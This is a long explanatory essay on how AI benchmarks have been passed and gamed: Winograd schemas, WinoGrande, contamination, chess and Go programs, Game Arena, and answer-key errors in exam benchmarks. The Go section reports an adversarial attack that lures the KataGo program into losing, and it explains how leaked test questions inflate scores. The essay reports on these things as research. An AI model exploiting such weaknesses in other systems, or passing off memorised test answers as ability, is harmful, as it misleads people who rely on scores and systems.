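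Levesque called such a pair a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis included two sentences about councilmen who refused demonstrators a permit. In one, they refused because "they" feared violence, and in the other, because "they" advocated it.

The pairs are meant to defeat guessing. A program that always picks the noun nearest to the pronoun will choose the suitcase both times and be right once. Any other rule that ignores the changed word also gives the same answer to both sentences, so it gets exactly one right. A contestant sees only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so such a rule will average 50%. To do better, a program has to respond to the changed word.

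It might still respond to that word without understanding the sentence, and some of Levesque's conditions are there to prevent this. Kocijan and colleagues list six:

- The two sentences are the same except for a word or two.
- Each contains two nouns or noun phrases and a pronoun that could refer to either.
- Changing the word reverses the natural answer.
- The answer does not follow from what the word can describe. A sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant fails, because pills cannot be pregnant.
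- The answer does not follow from which words often appear together. A sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because "it" was going fast fails, because people often write about fast racecars.
- Both sentences sound natural, and people understand them easily.

*The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) claimed that the test would be easy to score and hard to game. A person could finish 50 questions in about 25 minutes, and a contestant could not use jokes or evasions to avoid answering, as chatbots did in the Loebner contest. Their strongest claim was that anything that answered a series of these questions correctly was very probably "thinking in the full-bodied sense we usually reserve for people". They preferred a weaker claim, that it would be behaving in a way that, in people, shows thinking.

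They were right about the scoring, but checking the questions was hard. Kocijan and colleagues now admit that it is often unclear whether a sentence meets the conditions. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the schemas, could produce about three an hour, and many promising ideas failed. One began "Tom's books are full of mistakes" and then said that some of "them" were either foolish or worthless. Davis and his colleagues gave it up because "foolish mistake" is a much more common phrase than "foolish book". Most researchers use a version of the test with only 273 sentences.

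### From guessing to 90%

The only contest, held at a conference in 2016, ended before any Winograd schemas were used. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz explain in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* that it had two rounds. The first used 60 pronoun questions, mostly taken from books and articles. Such questions are easier to collect than schemas but have no twin sentence. The second round would have used schemas, but entrants needed a score of 90% to reach it, according to the organisers' website, Commonsense Reasoning.

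Four teams entered six programs, and the best score was 48%. Three of the programs had mishandled unexpected punctuation in the input files, and two of them reached 58% with corrected files. In *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*, 21 participants gave the intended answer 91% of the time on the organisers' materials. The organisers offered the contest again in 2018, but it never took place, and the sponsor, Nuance Communications, later withdrew the prize. So nobody won under the announced rules. The famous scores come from researchers who tested their own systems on the published sentences.

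Those scores rose quickly. In 2018, a program that searched the web for relevant knowledge got 57.1% of the 273 sentences right. The record was 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November, close to the 92% that people had scored on schemas from the same collection.

Both 2019 systems started with a language model pretrained to fill in missing words in a huge amount of text. Such a model can attempt a schema by replacing the pronoun with each noun in turn. It compares "because the trophy is too big" with "because the suitcase is too big" and picks the version it rates as more probable.

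In *Exploring Unsupervised Pretraining and Sentence Structure Modelling for Winograd Schema Challenge* (2019), the language model BERT by itself scored 52.0%, barely better than guessing. Further training on similar pronoun questions raised its score to 68.1%. The improvement was larger on sentences that word association could solve, an early sign that the model was learning shortcuts. The system in *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for Winograd Schema Challenge* (2019), which set the May record, was BERT trained on the same pronoun questions and a second training set made for the purpose.

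The designers had never intended to supply training examples. They wanted to test programs that could already understand pronouns, and saw no point in training a program specifically on schemas.

### WinoGrande

The November record used a stronger language model, RoBERTa, and a much larger training set. In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) set out to build a bigger and harder version of the challenge. They paid online workers to write about 77,000 questions and kept the 53,000 that other workers could answer reliably, but not by obvious word association.

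They then used software to look for patterns that people would miss. The program used a language model to turn each question into a list of numbers, then trained 64 very simple classifiers on random samples of these lists. If at least three-quarters of the classifiers' predictions for a question were right, some crude pattern probably gave away the answer, so the program could discard that question. It repeated this until it found few such questions.

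In one rejected pair of sentences, William could climb only beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones. The reason given was that "he" was weak in one sentence and that "he" was strong in the other. A system can work out who "he" is by matching the negative word, "weak", to the climber described negatively.

About 12,000 questions remained. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on these, and people scored 94%. But when Sakaguchi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on WinoGrande and tested it on Levesque's sentences, it scored 90.1%. They warned that this result might mean the older test overestimated machines' common sense.

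WinoGrande also has flaws. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the filtered questions had lost their twin, and that others were confusing or could be solved by association. In one, the text mentions "round tables" and "square tablecloths", and the solver must decide whether the tables or the tablecloths were square. By 2021 a system had scored 91.3% on WinoGrande too.

### Was the win hollow?

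Researchers found that word association could solve 37 of the 273 original sentences, or 13.6%. In one, a tree crashes through a roof, and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. Word association favors the roof because people write about repairing roofs much more often than about repairing trees.

These 37 sentences break the rules, but they explain little of the record score. A program that solved all of them and guessed the rest would score about 57%. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues retrained the winning system in *Back to Square One* (2021), and leaving these sentences out lowered its score only from 89.7% to 89.5%.

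Elazar and colleagues gave three broader explanations for the apparent progress: lax scoring, hidden clues in the sentences, and knowledge picked up from the training questions. To correct the scoring, they gave credit only when a system got both sentences of a pair right. To find hidden clues, they removed words until the question made no sense. In one version they deleted both nouns, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large". In another they kept only the clause with the pronoun, "because it is too large". A system that still does better than chance on these must be using something other than the meaning of the whole sentence.

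| What the system saw | Single sentences right | Both sentences of a pair right |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 89.7% | 79.4% |
| Both nouns removed | 60.7% | 40.4% |
| Only the part with the pronoun | 64.9% | 33.9% |
| Expected from guessing | 50% | 25% |

The ten-point drop under stricter scoring is less damaging than it looks. The test had 136 pairs of sentences. An accuracy of 89.7% means 28 wrong sentences, and 79.4% of pairs correct means 28 failed pairs, so every mistake was in a different pair. In those 28 pairs the system gave the same answer to both sentences, as if the changed word made no difference. In the other 108 it changed its answer correctly, which a rule that ignored the word could not do.

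The other results are harder to explain away. With the nouns missing, the system still solved 40% of pairs, when guessing would have solved 25%. One of the pairs it solved was the trophy pair, which Elazar and colleagues suspect it had memorised from the web.

Their third explanation is the most important because it concerns where the knowledge came from. To solve a schema about a ball that crashes through a table, a system must know that steel is hard, and one WinoGrande training question happens to supply that fact. But nobody could write enough training questions to cover everything people know about materials, let alone everything else. A system with common sense should already have most of this knowledge.

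Elazar and colleagues therefore tested six language models without the extra training. They replaced the pronoun with the correct noun, hid the word that differs between the paired sentences, and asked the models which of the two words belonged there. On WinoGrande the best model got 20.8% of pairs right, below the 25% expected from random guessing. This is possible because a model fails a pair whenever it prefers the same word in both sentences.

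They concluded that all the models performed at random, which overstates the result. On Levesque's own sentences, the best model got 57.6% of pairs right, and 54.8% after they removed the 37 easy ones. They preferred the WinoGrande figure because it contains fewer hidden clues, but acknowledged that its sentences are less natural, which could have confused models that had never seen the format.

A year earlier, the much larger language model GPT-3 had scored 88.3% on the original test after seeing at most a few dozen examples. Training on thousands of similar questions cannot explain that score, but the presence of the test in GPT-3's training text might. The 2012 proposal described the test as "Google-proof", provided that nobody had posted the answers on the web, but its designers then posted the schemas there with their answers. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) reports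 that one large public collection of training text contains 58.2% of the test and another about 30%.

### Hofstadter's warning

In a February 2011 email to Davis, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that would solve it without solving the problem of understanding. He called Winograd's sentence a great example, but only one type among thousands. He thought a prize would attract clever engineers to a narrow puzzle and away from the deeper question.

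Others made similar objections. Ed Hovy, a language researcher, told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student could probably solve the challenge with the right resources. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when his team set the May 2019 record. In 2013 several researchers suggested also requiring programs to explain their answers. The designers decided against this because they had no clear way to mark the explanations.

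In 2022 Davis and Morgenstern joined Kocijan in conceding that the critics had been right. Solving the schemas, they wrote, is no surrogate for common-sense reasoning, "let alone for intelligence". They had assumed that machines would need common sense to resolve these pronouns because people seem to use it. The 2012 proposal had suggested that a system would need an explicit store of knowledge, but added that if statistical approaches worked better, "so be it".

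Hofstadter was right about what a high score would prove in 2019, but only partly right about how researchers would get one. The extra training on pronouns was the kind of narrow engineering he had in mind, but researchers had built the underlying models for language in general and used them for many other tasks. That leaves open whether his criticism still applies to later, more capable versions of the same technology.

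### Newer models on corrected tests

Gevers and colleagues rewrote WinoGrande's validation questions so that the missing noun came at the end. All ten models they tested scored lower on the new versions, by 6 to 12 percentage points. The largest version of Llama 2, for example, fell from 78% to 70%. Memorising the questions had little effect on the scores, so the models seem to have been sensitive to the wording.

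The size of the drop is uncertain, because the scoring changed along with the sentences. Gevers and colleagues scored the original questions by comparing how probable the words after the noun were, and the rewritten ones by comparing the nouns themselves. The models they tested were released between 2022 and 2024, and all were weaker than the best of that period. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande, below the human score of 94%.

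Another corrected version, *Concept-Reversed Winograd Schema Challenge* (2024), changes the nouns so that word association points to the wrong answer. Models performed worse on it too, as one would expect if they rely partly on association.

Stronger models still make this kind of mistake. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked 200 of the original questions and removed five bad ones, so that a perfect score was possible. Most of the models they tested, including o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, failed a question about someone who stirred coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea because "it" got full of ink. "It" is the coffee, but pens are usually the things full of ink. One such error is little evidence of how often a model fails, but it does show that a model can do advanced mathematics and still misread a sentence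 that most adults would read without noticing any ambiguity.

### The car wash

In February 2026 a new common-sense question spread online. A person wants to wash a car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should the person walk or drive? Four leading chat assistants recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. In a later test of 53 models, only five answered correctly every time.

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that even the answer "drive" is weak evidence of common sense. A model might give it because the car has to be there, or because the model tends to recommend driving. Asking about a person who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash separates these explanations, because walking is then the better answer.

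This applies Levesque's idea of paired sentences to practical advice. In each pair, one option is more demanding, like driving, and is right in only one of the two versions. Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs with the help of a language model, kept only those on which human raters agreed, and tested ten models in July 2026. The table shows how often the raters and some of the models chose the more demanding option.

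| | When it was needed | When it was not needed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

On the first column alone, Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect score and four of these five models do roughly as well as humans. The second column shows that part of this success comes from caution. On the difference between the columns, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about level with the raters (0.876 against 0.867) and the other nine models were worse. The human figure is somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the questions.

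The models did worst when an object had to be at the destination, as at the car wash. They chose correctly in 73% of these cases, compared with at least 92% for every other type. GPT-5.4 was correct in only 47%. Asking models to reason step by step, or to list what the goal requires, did not reliably help.

Li and colleagues also tested seven models whose internal probabilities they could read, varying the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. A model that understood the problem would favour driving to much the same degree at every distance. In all seven, the preference for walking weakened as the distance grew, just as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. The need for the car made the models favour driving more, but it did not remove the effect of distance. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, usually answered "drive", but largely because it was less likely to recommend walking to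 any destination. Its preference for walking was weak even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away.

That is good evidence of right answers given for poor reasons, but it comes from seven models that anyone can download, and the leading companies' models may work differently. The July tests also took place before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

### What still holds in 2026

The strongest part of the 2021 criticism was that systems succeeded only after training on thousands of similar sentences. That applies to BERT and RoBERTa but describes current models poorly, since they can handle questions about couches, copy shops and car washes that nobody wrote for a pronoun test. A critic who still says that machines merely match word patterns would have to explain how most of these models change their answer correctly in most of Li and colleagues' pairs.

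A high score on a few hundred sentences that have been online for years is weak evidence of common sense in any system, and the designers' concession applies no matter which model earned the score. But the newer tests suggest that the problem with today's models is reliability. They have a great deal of everyday knowledge but sometimes fail to use it when a familiar cue, such as a short distance, suggests the wrong answer.

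The evidence on explanations is much older. Kocijan and colleagues reported in 2022 that systems that chose the right noun often could not identify the correct reason for the choice. Critics should test current models before assuming the same is true of them. Marking explanations is also still difficult, even with a machine as the judge. When Li and colleagues told a model which hidden requirement each pair was about, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong in the versions where the requirement did not apply. Without that hint, it made no mistakes.

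Contamination would be easier to check, because Davis wrote another 60 schemas in 2015 that were still unpublished in 2022. If current models solve both sentences in these pairs about as often as in the published pairs, memorization cannot be the main reason for their scores.

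## Whether winning at a game carries over to anything else

Decades before the Winograd challenge, chess researchers also assumed that a machine would need the same abilities as people to match them at a task. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavour. Newell and Simon also expected a computer champion within ten years, but that took almost forty.

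Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, admitted in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) that chess was perhaps of no practical importance, but thought a solution might "act as a wedge" in attacking more significant problems. He listed eight kinds of machine that might follow, including ones for designing electrical filters, routing telephone calls, translating languages and orchestrating a melody.

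Shannon also noted that people generally believe skilful chess requires thinking, so a good chess machine would force us either to admit that machines might think or to narrow what we mean by "thinking". Many people later narrowed the meaning, which is known as the AI effect.

A system that wins at a game might also do other tasks, or its method might be useful in other systems even if the winner can only play the game. Shannon hoped for the second: that solving chess would act as a "wedge" in attacking other problems.

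### How a chess program searches

A perfect chess player would follow every line of play to the end of the game. Shannon estimated that this would mean calculating 10¹²⁰ variations, and that a machine checking one every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years. A practical program has to stop after a few moves and estimate who is ahead. Shannon's rough formula counts a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, with small adjustments for weak pawns and freedom of movement.

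The program then works backwards from these estimates. In Shannon's example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best reply leaves White at +1 after the first move, −7 after the second and −6 after the third. White should assume that Black will find these replies, and so choose the first of its three moves.

Later programs reach the same answer with less work by using alpha-beta pruning. Suppose the program has checked the first move and found that it guarantees +1. If the first reply it checks to the second move is worth −7, it can skip the other two replies, because Black already has a way to make this move worse for White than the first one. If the first reply it checks to the third move also rules that move out, the program evaluates five positions instead of nine.

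Pruning saves more work the deeper a chess program searches. Reddy's 1988 address gave about 35 possible moves a turn, which good pruning reduces to the equivalent of about 6. Looking 12 half-moves ahead, or six moves by each side, would then take about 2.2 billion positions (6¹²) instead of 3.4 million trillion (35¹²). McCarthy's *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) gives 200 million positions a second as the speed needed to beat a world champion by brute force. At that speed, the pruned search takes 11 seconds and the full one more than 500 years.

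### Deep Blue

Kasparov won his first match against Deep Blue in 1996. IBM then redesigned the machine's chess chip so that it evaluated more than 8,000 features of a position, up from about 6,400, and Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½. Mani attributes its success to the specialised chip, a search run on many processors at once, a mixture of fast and slow evaluations, deeper searches of selected lines and a database of grandmaster games. Deep Blue's designers received the $100,000 Fredkin Prize for the win.

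In 1988, Reddy correctly predicted that the winner would not resemble a human expert. Even the Deep Blue FAQ denied that the machine used AI. McCarty (1997) circulated the FAQ to an email list for humanities scholars in *Deep Blue and human intelligence*. A reply on the list, *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI*, called the win a feat of engineering that had little to do with AI's claims about psychology.

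Drew McDermott, who had mocked programmers for naming a loop "UNDERSTAND", defended Deep Blue in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* He compared denying that it thought about chess to denying that an airplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings, and noted that chess masters could read a log of its computations perfectly well. This is a good answer to people who object only to the method. But he called Deep Blue a "little bit" intelligent and conceded that its tremendous knowledge covered an incredibly narrow area.

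Deep Blue's skill would not have carried over even to a wider chessboard, if John McCarthy was right. He proposed imagining chess on a board of 8 by 32 squares, and thought people would play almost as well as on the normal board but programs like Deep Blue would be unable to search deeply. Cohn describes the property such programs would lack, which McCarthy called elaboration tolerance. A system has it if small changes to a problem require only small changes to the system.

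### Racing fruit flies

In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists use to study inheritance. In *AI as Sport*, McCarthy (1997) complained that chess research had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race, which would have produced some science but mainly very fast flies.

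McCarthy's evidence was a list of human chess methods that programmers had given up in order to win tournaments. People consider only promising moves, and early programs did too. Unlike alpha-beta pruning, this method can discard a good move by mistake, and around 1969 programmers switched to checking every move. One early Soviet program could reject a move because it resembled one that had failed in a similar position, but its successors rejected the same moves millions of times. People also divide the board into areas, study each one separately and then consider how they interact, whereas programs treated the board as a whole.

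He thought that programs would need all three abilities for problems harder than chess. To encourage research on them, he proposed tournaments with strict limits on computing, perhaps one second per move on identical machines. He also blamed funders. In the 1970s he told a DARPA manager how a student's program for finding checkmates contributed to recognizing complex patterns in general. The manager accepted the point but asked that the student's dissertation not acknowledge DARPA's support.

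The complaint counts against the view that challenges are good research tools, because a contest that rewards only winning gives entrants no reason to prefer methods that others can reuse. McCarthy also made a testable claim about the missing abilities. He argued that dividing up the position was "absolutely necessary" in Go, where a player can have up to 361 possible moves, too many for a computer to check them all.

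### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016, brought back the selective search that chess programmers had abandoned. According to Mani, it used one neural network to choose promising moves and another to judge positions. McCarthy was therefore right that a Go program would have to ignore most moves. But he expected progress to come from researchers who understood the mechanisms of human play, and AlphaGo's designers did not have to specify how to divide the board. If its networks do anything similar, they learned it in training.

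A later version, AlphaZero, learned from only the rules by playing against itself. KataGo, a Go program that anyone can download, learns in much the same way. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) explains the process. A network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. A search then explores those moves and usually finds a better one than the network's first suggestion. Training adjusts the network so that its suggestions come closer to the search's choices and its estimates come closer to the actual results. The improved network then guides the next round of games.

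In February 1950 Scientific American quoted Shannon's view that the chief weakness of a chess machine was that "it will not learn by its mistakes". AlphaZero did not have that weakness, and its training method carried over from one game to another, producing superhuman play at chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the network that mastered Go could not play chess.

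### Beating a superhuman program

A Go player captures stones by surrounding them. Wang and colleagues trained a program to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring. The attacker won 97% of games against KataGo running at a strength well above that of the best human players. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often fell only one move before it lost the ring. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of games.

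The attacker was a poor Go player that lost to human amateurs. Training it took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it learned little beyond how to exploit one weakness. A Go expert on the research team learned the trick from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without help from a computer. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would be almost certain to beat anyone.

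KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the trick was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of its games against the improved program. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that the developers then added more examples, but another version of the attack won 56% of games against a KataGo network from May 2024.

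KataGo's skill did not carry over to some strange positions in Go itself, even though people handle those positions easily. The attack was arguably unfair, since its program played game after game against an opponent that could not learn from its losses, and a person might show exploitable habits under the same conditions. But the expert needed only game records to learn the attack. The result shows that years of wins against strong opponents can leave such a weakness undiscovered, though not that every system trained this way has one, since Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

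### Watson

In 2011 IBM's Watson beat the champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter at *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz on general knowledge. Watson collected many possible answers from a large store of text, scored the evidence for each, and pressed the buzzer only when an answer scored high enough. Since the quiz covers almost every subject, Watson seemed much more likely than Deep Blue to be useful elsewhere.

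IBM promoted Watson for medicine, with poor results. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent about $62 million on a Watson system to advise on cancer treatment, then shelved it. In 2022 IBM sold much of its Watson Health business.

A quiz clue has one accepted short answer, which somebody has usually written down, whereas a cancer patient's records may be incomplete and good doctors can disagree about the best treatment. Watson could also skip difficult clues, but doctors need advice most on difficult cases. However, IBM used the Watson name for many different products, so a medical product's failure is only weak evidence about what the quiz program's methods could do.

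### What AlphaFold owes to Go

People often cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a result of the company's work on games. Cohn reports the claim that it solved a 50-year-old grand challenge in biology. If it grew out of AlphaGo, then work on a board game led to about as useful a result as Shannon could have hoped for.

AlphaFold is only loosely connected to DeepMind's work on Go. It learned from protein structures that scientists had worked out by experiment, without the self-play or the search through a tree of moves that AlphaGo used. Working on Go gave DeepMind experience with large neural networks and a reputation that helped it attract talent, and both were probably valuable. But neural networks had transformed image recognition before AlphaGo's first match, so AlphaFold might have been possible without Go.

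AlphaTensor is a clearer case of a game-playing method carrying over to another problem. In 2022 DeepMind turned the search for faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) into a single-player game and applied a version of AlphaZero's method to it. For some matrix sizes, the system found procedures that use fewer multiplications than the best ones known before.

That worked because the problem could be set up as a game. A computer can instantly check whether a procedure is correct and count its steps, so the system could practise as much as it needed to. Cohn points out that games are usually closed worlds, in which a short tutorial can describe every object and every legal move. A hospital can't be described so completely. The method will probably carry over best to problems with exact rules and automatic scoring. These include some important problems in mathematics and engineering,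 but not most everyday work.

### General models that play games

Researchers had tried to test for broader skill before language models became good at it. Cohn describes a competition in which programs had to play ten video games that only the organisers had seen. The competition's designer argued that building a system to solve particular games does not necessarily show whether it can solve games in general.

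Language models can attempt almost any game that can be described in text, but their results at chess have been erratic. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) cites a 2023 estimate that GPT-3.5 Turbo had an Elo chess rating of about 1750, which would make it a decent club player. *LLM CHESS* (2025) rated o3, a much newer model, at 758 on a low reasoning setting. The two figures are not directly comparable. In *LLM CHESS* the model has to choose actions in a conversation as well as find good moves, so its score also depends on how well it follows instructions.

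Training on chess makes a great difference. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* also reports that a Llama language model trained on chess reached an estimated rating of 2630, which would make it stronger than about 90% of human grandmasters. The estimate comes from games against a chess engine, not against people. Still, it suggests that a type of network designed for text can learn chess very well, and that general models play badly largely because they have had too little of the right training.

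*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether models' skill at one game carries over to another. It tested leading models available in February 2026 at chess, two-player poker and Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify the liars among them. The models could not use chess engines or other tools.

In chess, each pair of models played 40 games. The models received the position and the previous moves, but no list of legal moves. A model lost the game if it failed four times in a row to produce a legal move. In poker, each pair played 20,000 hands. To reduce the effect of luck, the researchers dealt every sequence of cards twice, with the players' seats swapped.

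The table gives results for nine models that played both chess and poker. The chess scale sets the lowest-rated model at 0, so its ratings are not comparable to human ratings. The poker column shows average winnings per 100 hands in big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand).

| Model | Chess rating | Poker winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | −15.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 | +5.5 |
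| o3 | 1009 | +29.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 | −19.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +12.8 |

The chess and poker rankings are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of about 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The chess ratings imply that Gemini 3 Pro would score more than 99% against Claude Opus 4.5, but at poker Gemini lost money overall and Opus made a profit. Nine models are too few for a precise estimate, and a weak relation could easily have been missed.

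Some of the difference may come from playing style. GPT-5.2 voluntarily put money into the pot in 96% of its hands, and Gemini 3 Pro in 55%. Gemini may have been too cautious for a game with one opponent, where folding often loses money. But Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash also led at Werewolf, and GPT-5 mini came last at both Werewolf and poker, so results carry over between some games.

The chess games also suggest where the models began to struggle. They were roughly level in the opening, where published games offer plenty of examples, but the weaker ones fell behind in the middle of the game. Illegal moves and formatting errors became more common later on. When free to choose, the models all favoured the Sicilian Defence, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran a second version that began from 20 different openings. The ranking stayed much the same, which makes memorised openings an unlikely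 explanation for the differences between the models.

Deep Blue played superb chess and could do nothing else. A general model can write software, solve hard mathematics problems and play chess, but in early 2026 it could still lose a game by failing to find a legal move. Its broad abilities did not come from chess, and evidently it did not need to play chess well to have them. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra may play much better, but a high rating would be hard to interpret if their developers had trained them on chess.

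Game challenges are more informative now if they use games that nobody could have practised, as the interactive ARC puzzles are meant to do. McCarthy's wide chessboard would be easy to add. If a model played ordinary chess well and could play nearly as well on the wide board after being given only a sentence about it, it would have the elaboration tolerance that Deep Blue lacked. The testers would have to keep chess engines and programming tools away from the model, because if it could write code, it could build its own engine for the wide board, which would be impressive programming but would not show that the model itself could play.

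## Whether the scores can be believed: exam and coding benchmarks

Most claims about a general model's capability now rest on the scores its developers report for exams covering many subjects and for sets of programming tasks, rather than on chess. Critics argue that a test may not measure the ability it is named after. The score itself can also be wrong, because the model had already seen the questions, the answer key contained mistakes, or the developer published only its best result.

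### Six tests and how long they lasted

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) designed *GLUE* to reward models whose knowledge of language carried over from one task to another, so they included some tasks with very little training data, where a model that learned each task from scratch would do badly. They claimed that GLUE tests general language understanding, which Raji and colleagues dispute. Models overtook non-expert humans on GLUE in little more than a year, so Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) replaced it with *SuperGLUE*, a set of harder tasks in the same style. Microsoft's DeBERTa passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE in January 2021.

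Hendrycks and colleagues introduced MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It covers 57 subjects, and each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%. *UL2* (2022), which describes a language model from Google, makes the usual claim that a strong score requires extensive world knowledge and problem-solving skills. UL2 scored 39.2% and an older model 27.5%. In December 2023 Google reported 90.0% for Gemini Ultra, just above the 89.8% that Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated for human experts. Google let the model try each question 32 times to get that score. With the usual method it scored 83.7%.

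The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI then collected questions that leading models could not answer. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presented them as the "final closed-ended academic benchmark" of its kind. A year later the paper appeared in *Nature* as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), without the word "final" and with the benchmark's name shortened to HLE. Both versions warned that a high score alone would not suggest AGI. The leading models scored about 8% at launch. GPT-5 later scored 25.3%, and in November 2025 Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. Models have since improved a great deal.

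SWE-bench, from 2023, tests whether models can repair real software. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a checked selection of its tasks as a more reliable measure of how well models solve real-world software issues. Eighteen months later, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on that selection. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the test independently, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

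| Test | Launch | Claim made for it | How long it lasted | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | April 2018 | General language understanding | About a year to pass non-expert humans | Of historical interest |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | The same, with harder tasks | 20 months to pass the human baseline | Of historical interest |
| MMLU | September 2020 | Broad knowledge and problem solving | 39 months to reach 90% | Missing from reports on new leading models |
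| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Expert-level ability on closed-ended academic questions | From 8% to 37.5% in ten months | Answer key in dispute; a regularly updated version planned |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | Fixing real software problems | 18 months until OpenAI dropped it | Widely distrusted |
| SWE-bench Pro | September 2025 | Longer, more realistic programming tasks | From 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months | OpenAI no longer recommends it |

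### Leaked questions

Suppose a test has 500 questions, and 100 of them have leaked into a model's training material. The model can solve half of such questions without having seen the answers. It recalls the answers to the 100 leaked questions and works out 200 of the other 400, so it scores 300 out of 500, or 60%.

A model with true ability *a* scores *l* + (1 − *l*)*a* when it has memorised a share *l* of the answers. The same 20% leak would lift a model with a true ability of 90% by only 2 points. Leaks therefore help weak models most and make the gaps between models look smaller than they are. In this example, the leak would also put the weaker model ahead of a rival that scored 58% without memorising any answers.

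One way to measure the effect is to write a new version of the test. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems public since 2021, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They had people write about 1,200 new problems without help from language models, and matched them to the old ones for difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new set, called GSM1k.

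Several families of models did worse on the new problems than on the old ones at almost every model size. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of the old questions tended to drop further, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. But the leading models' scores fell very little, and every model could solve many new problems, so leakage did not explain most of what the models could do.

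### Wrong answer keys

If a test's answer key is wrong on 6% of the questions, a perfect system will score about 94%, because the marker will reject its correct answers to those questions. A system that scores much higher must be giving some of the same wrong answers as the key. It may have learned them from a leaked copy of the key, or it may have learned the same misconceptions as the examiner.

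The figure is realistic for MMLU. Gema, Leang and colleagues rechecked thousands of its questions in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) and estimated that 6.49% contained errors. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. Some questions had the wrong answer marked as correct, while others were unclear or had more than one right answer. A good model can still be marked correct on the latter by chance, so the true ceiling is probably a little higher than the simple calculation suggests. Even so, once several models had passed 90%, a gap of a point or two between them could easily have come from the faulty questions.

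Humanity's Last Exam has a worse problem with wrong answer keys because of how its makers chose the questions. They offered $500,000 in prizes and accepted a question for review only if leading models failed it. A question with a wrong key passes this filter easily, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong.

Suppose that people submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong answer keys, and that the models can answer 80% of the rest. The filter removes the 760 sound questions that the models can answer and keeps the other 190, along with nearly all of the 50 with wrong keys. The share of questions with wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21%. The real filter was about as strict, since more than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer correctly. Human reviewers then had to find the errors, but the organisers did not expect them to check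 every solution in full.

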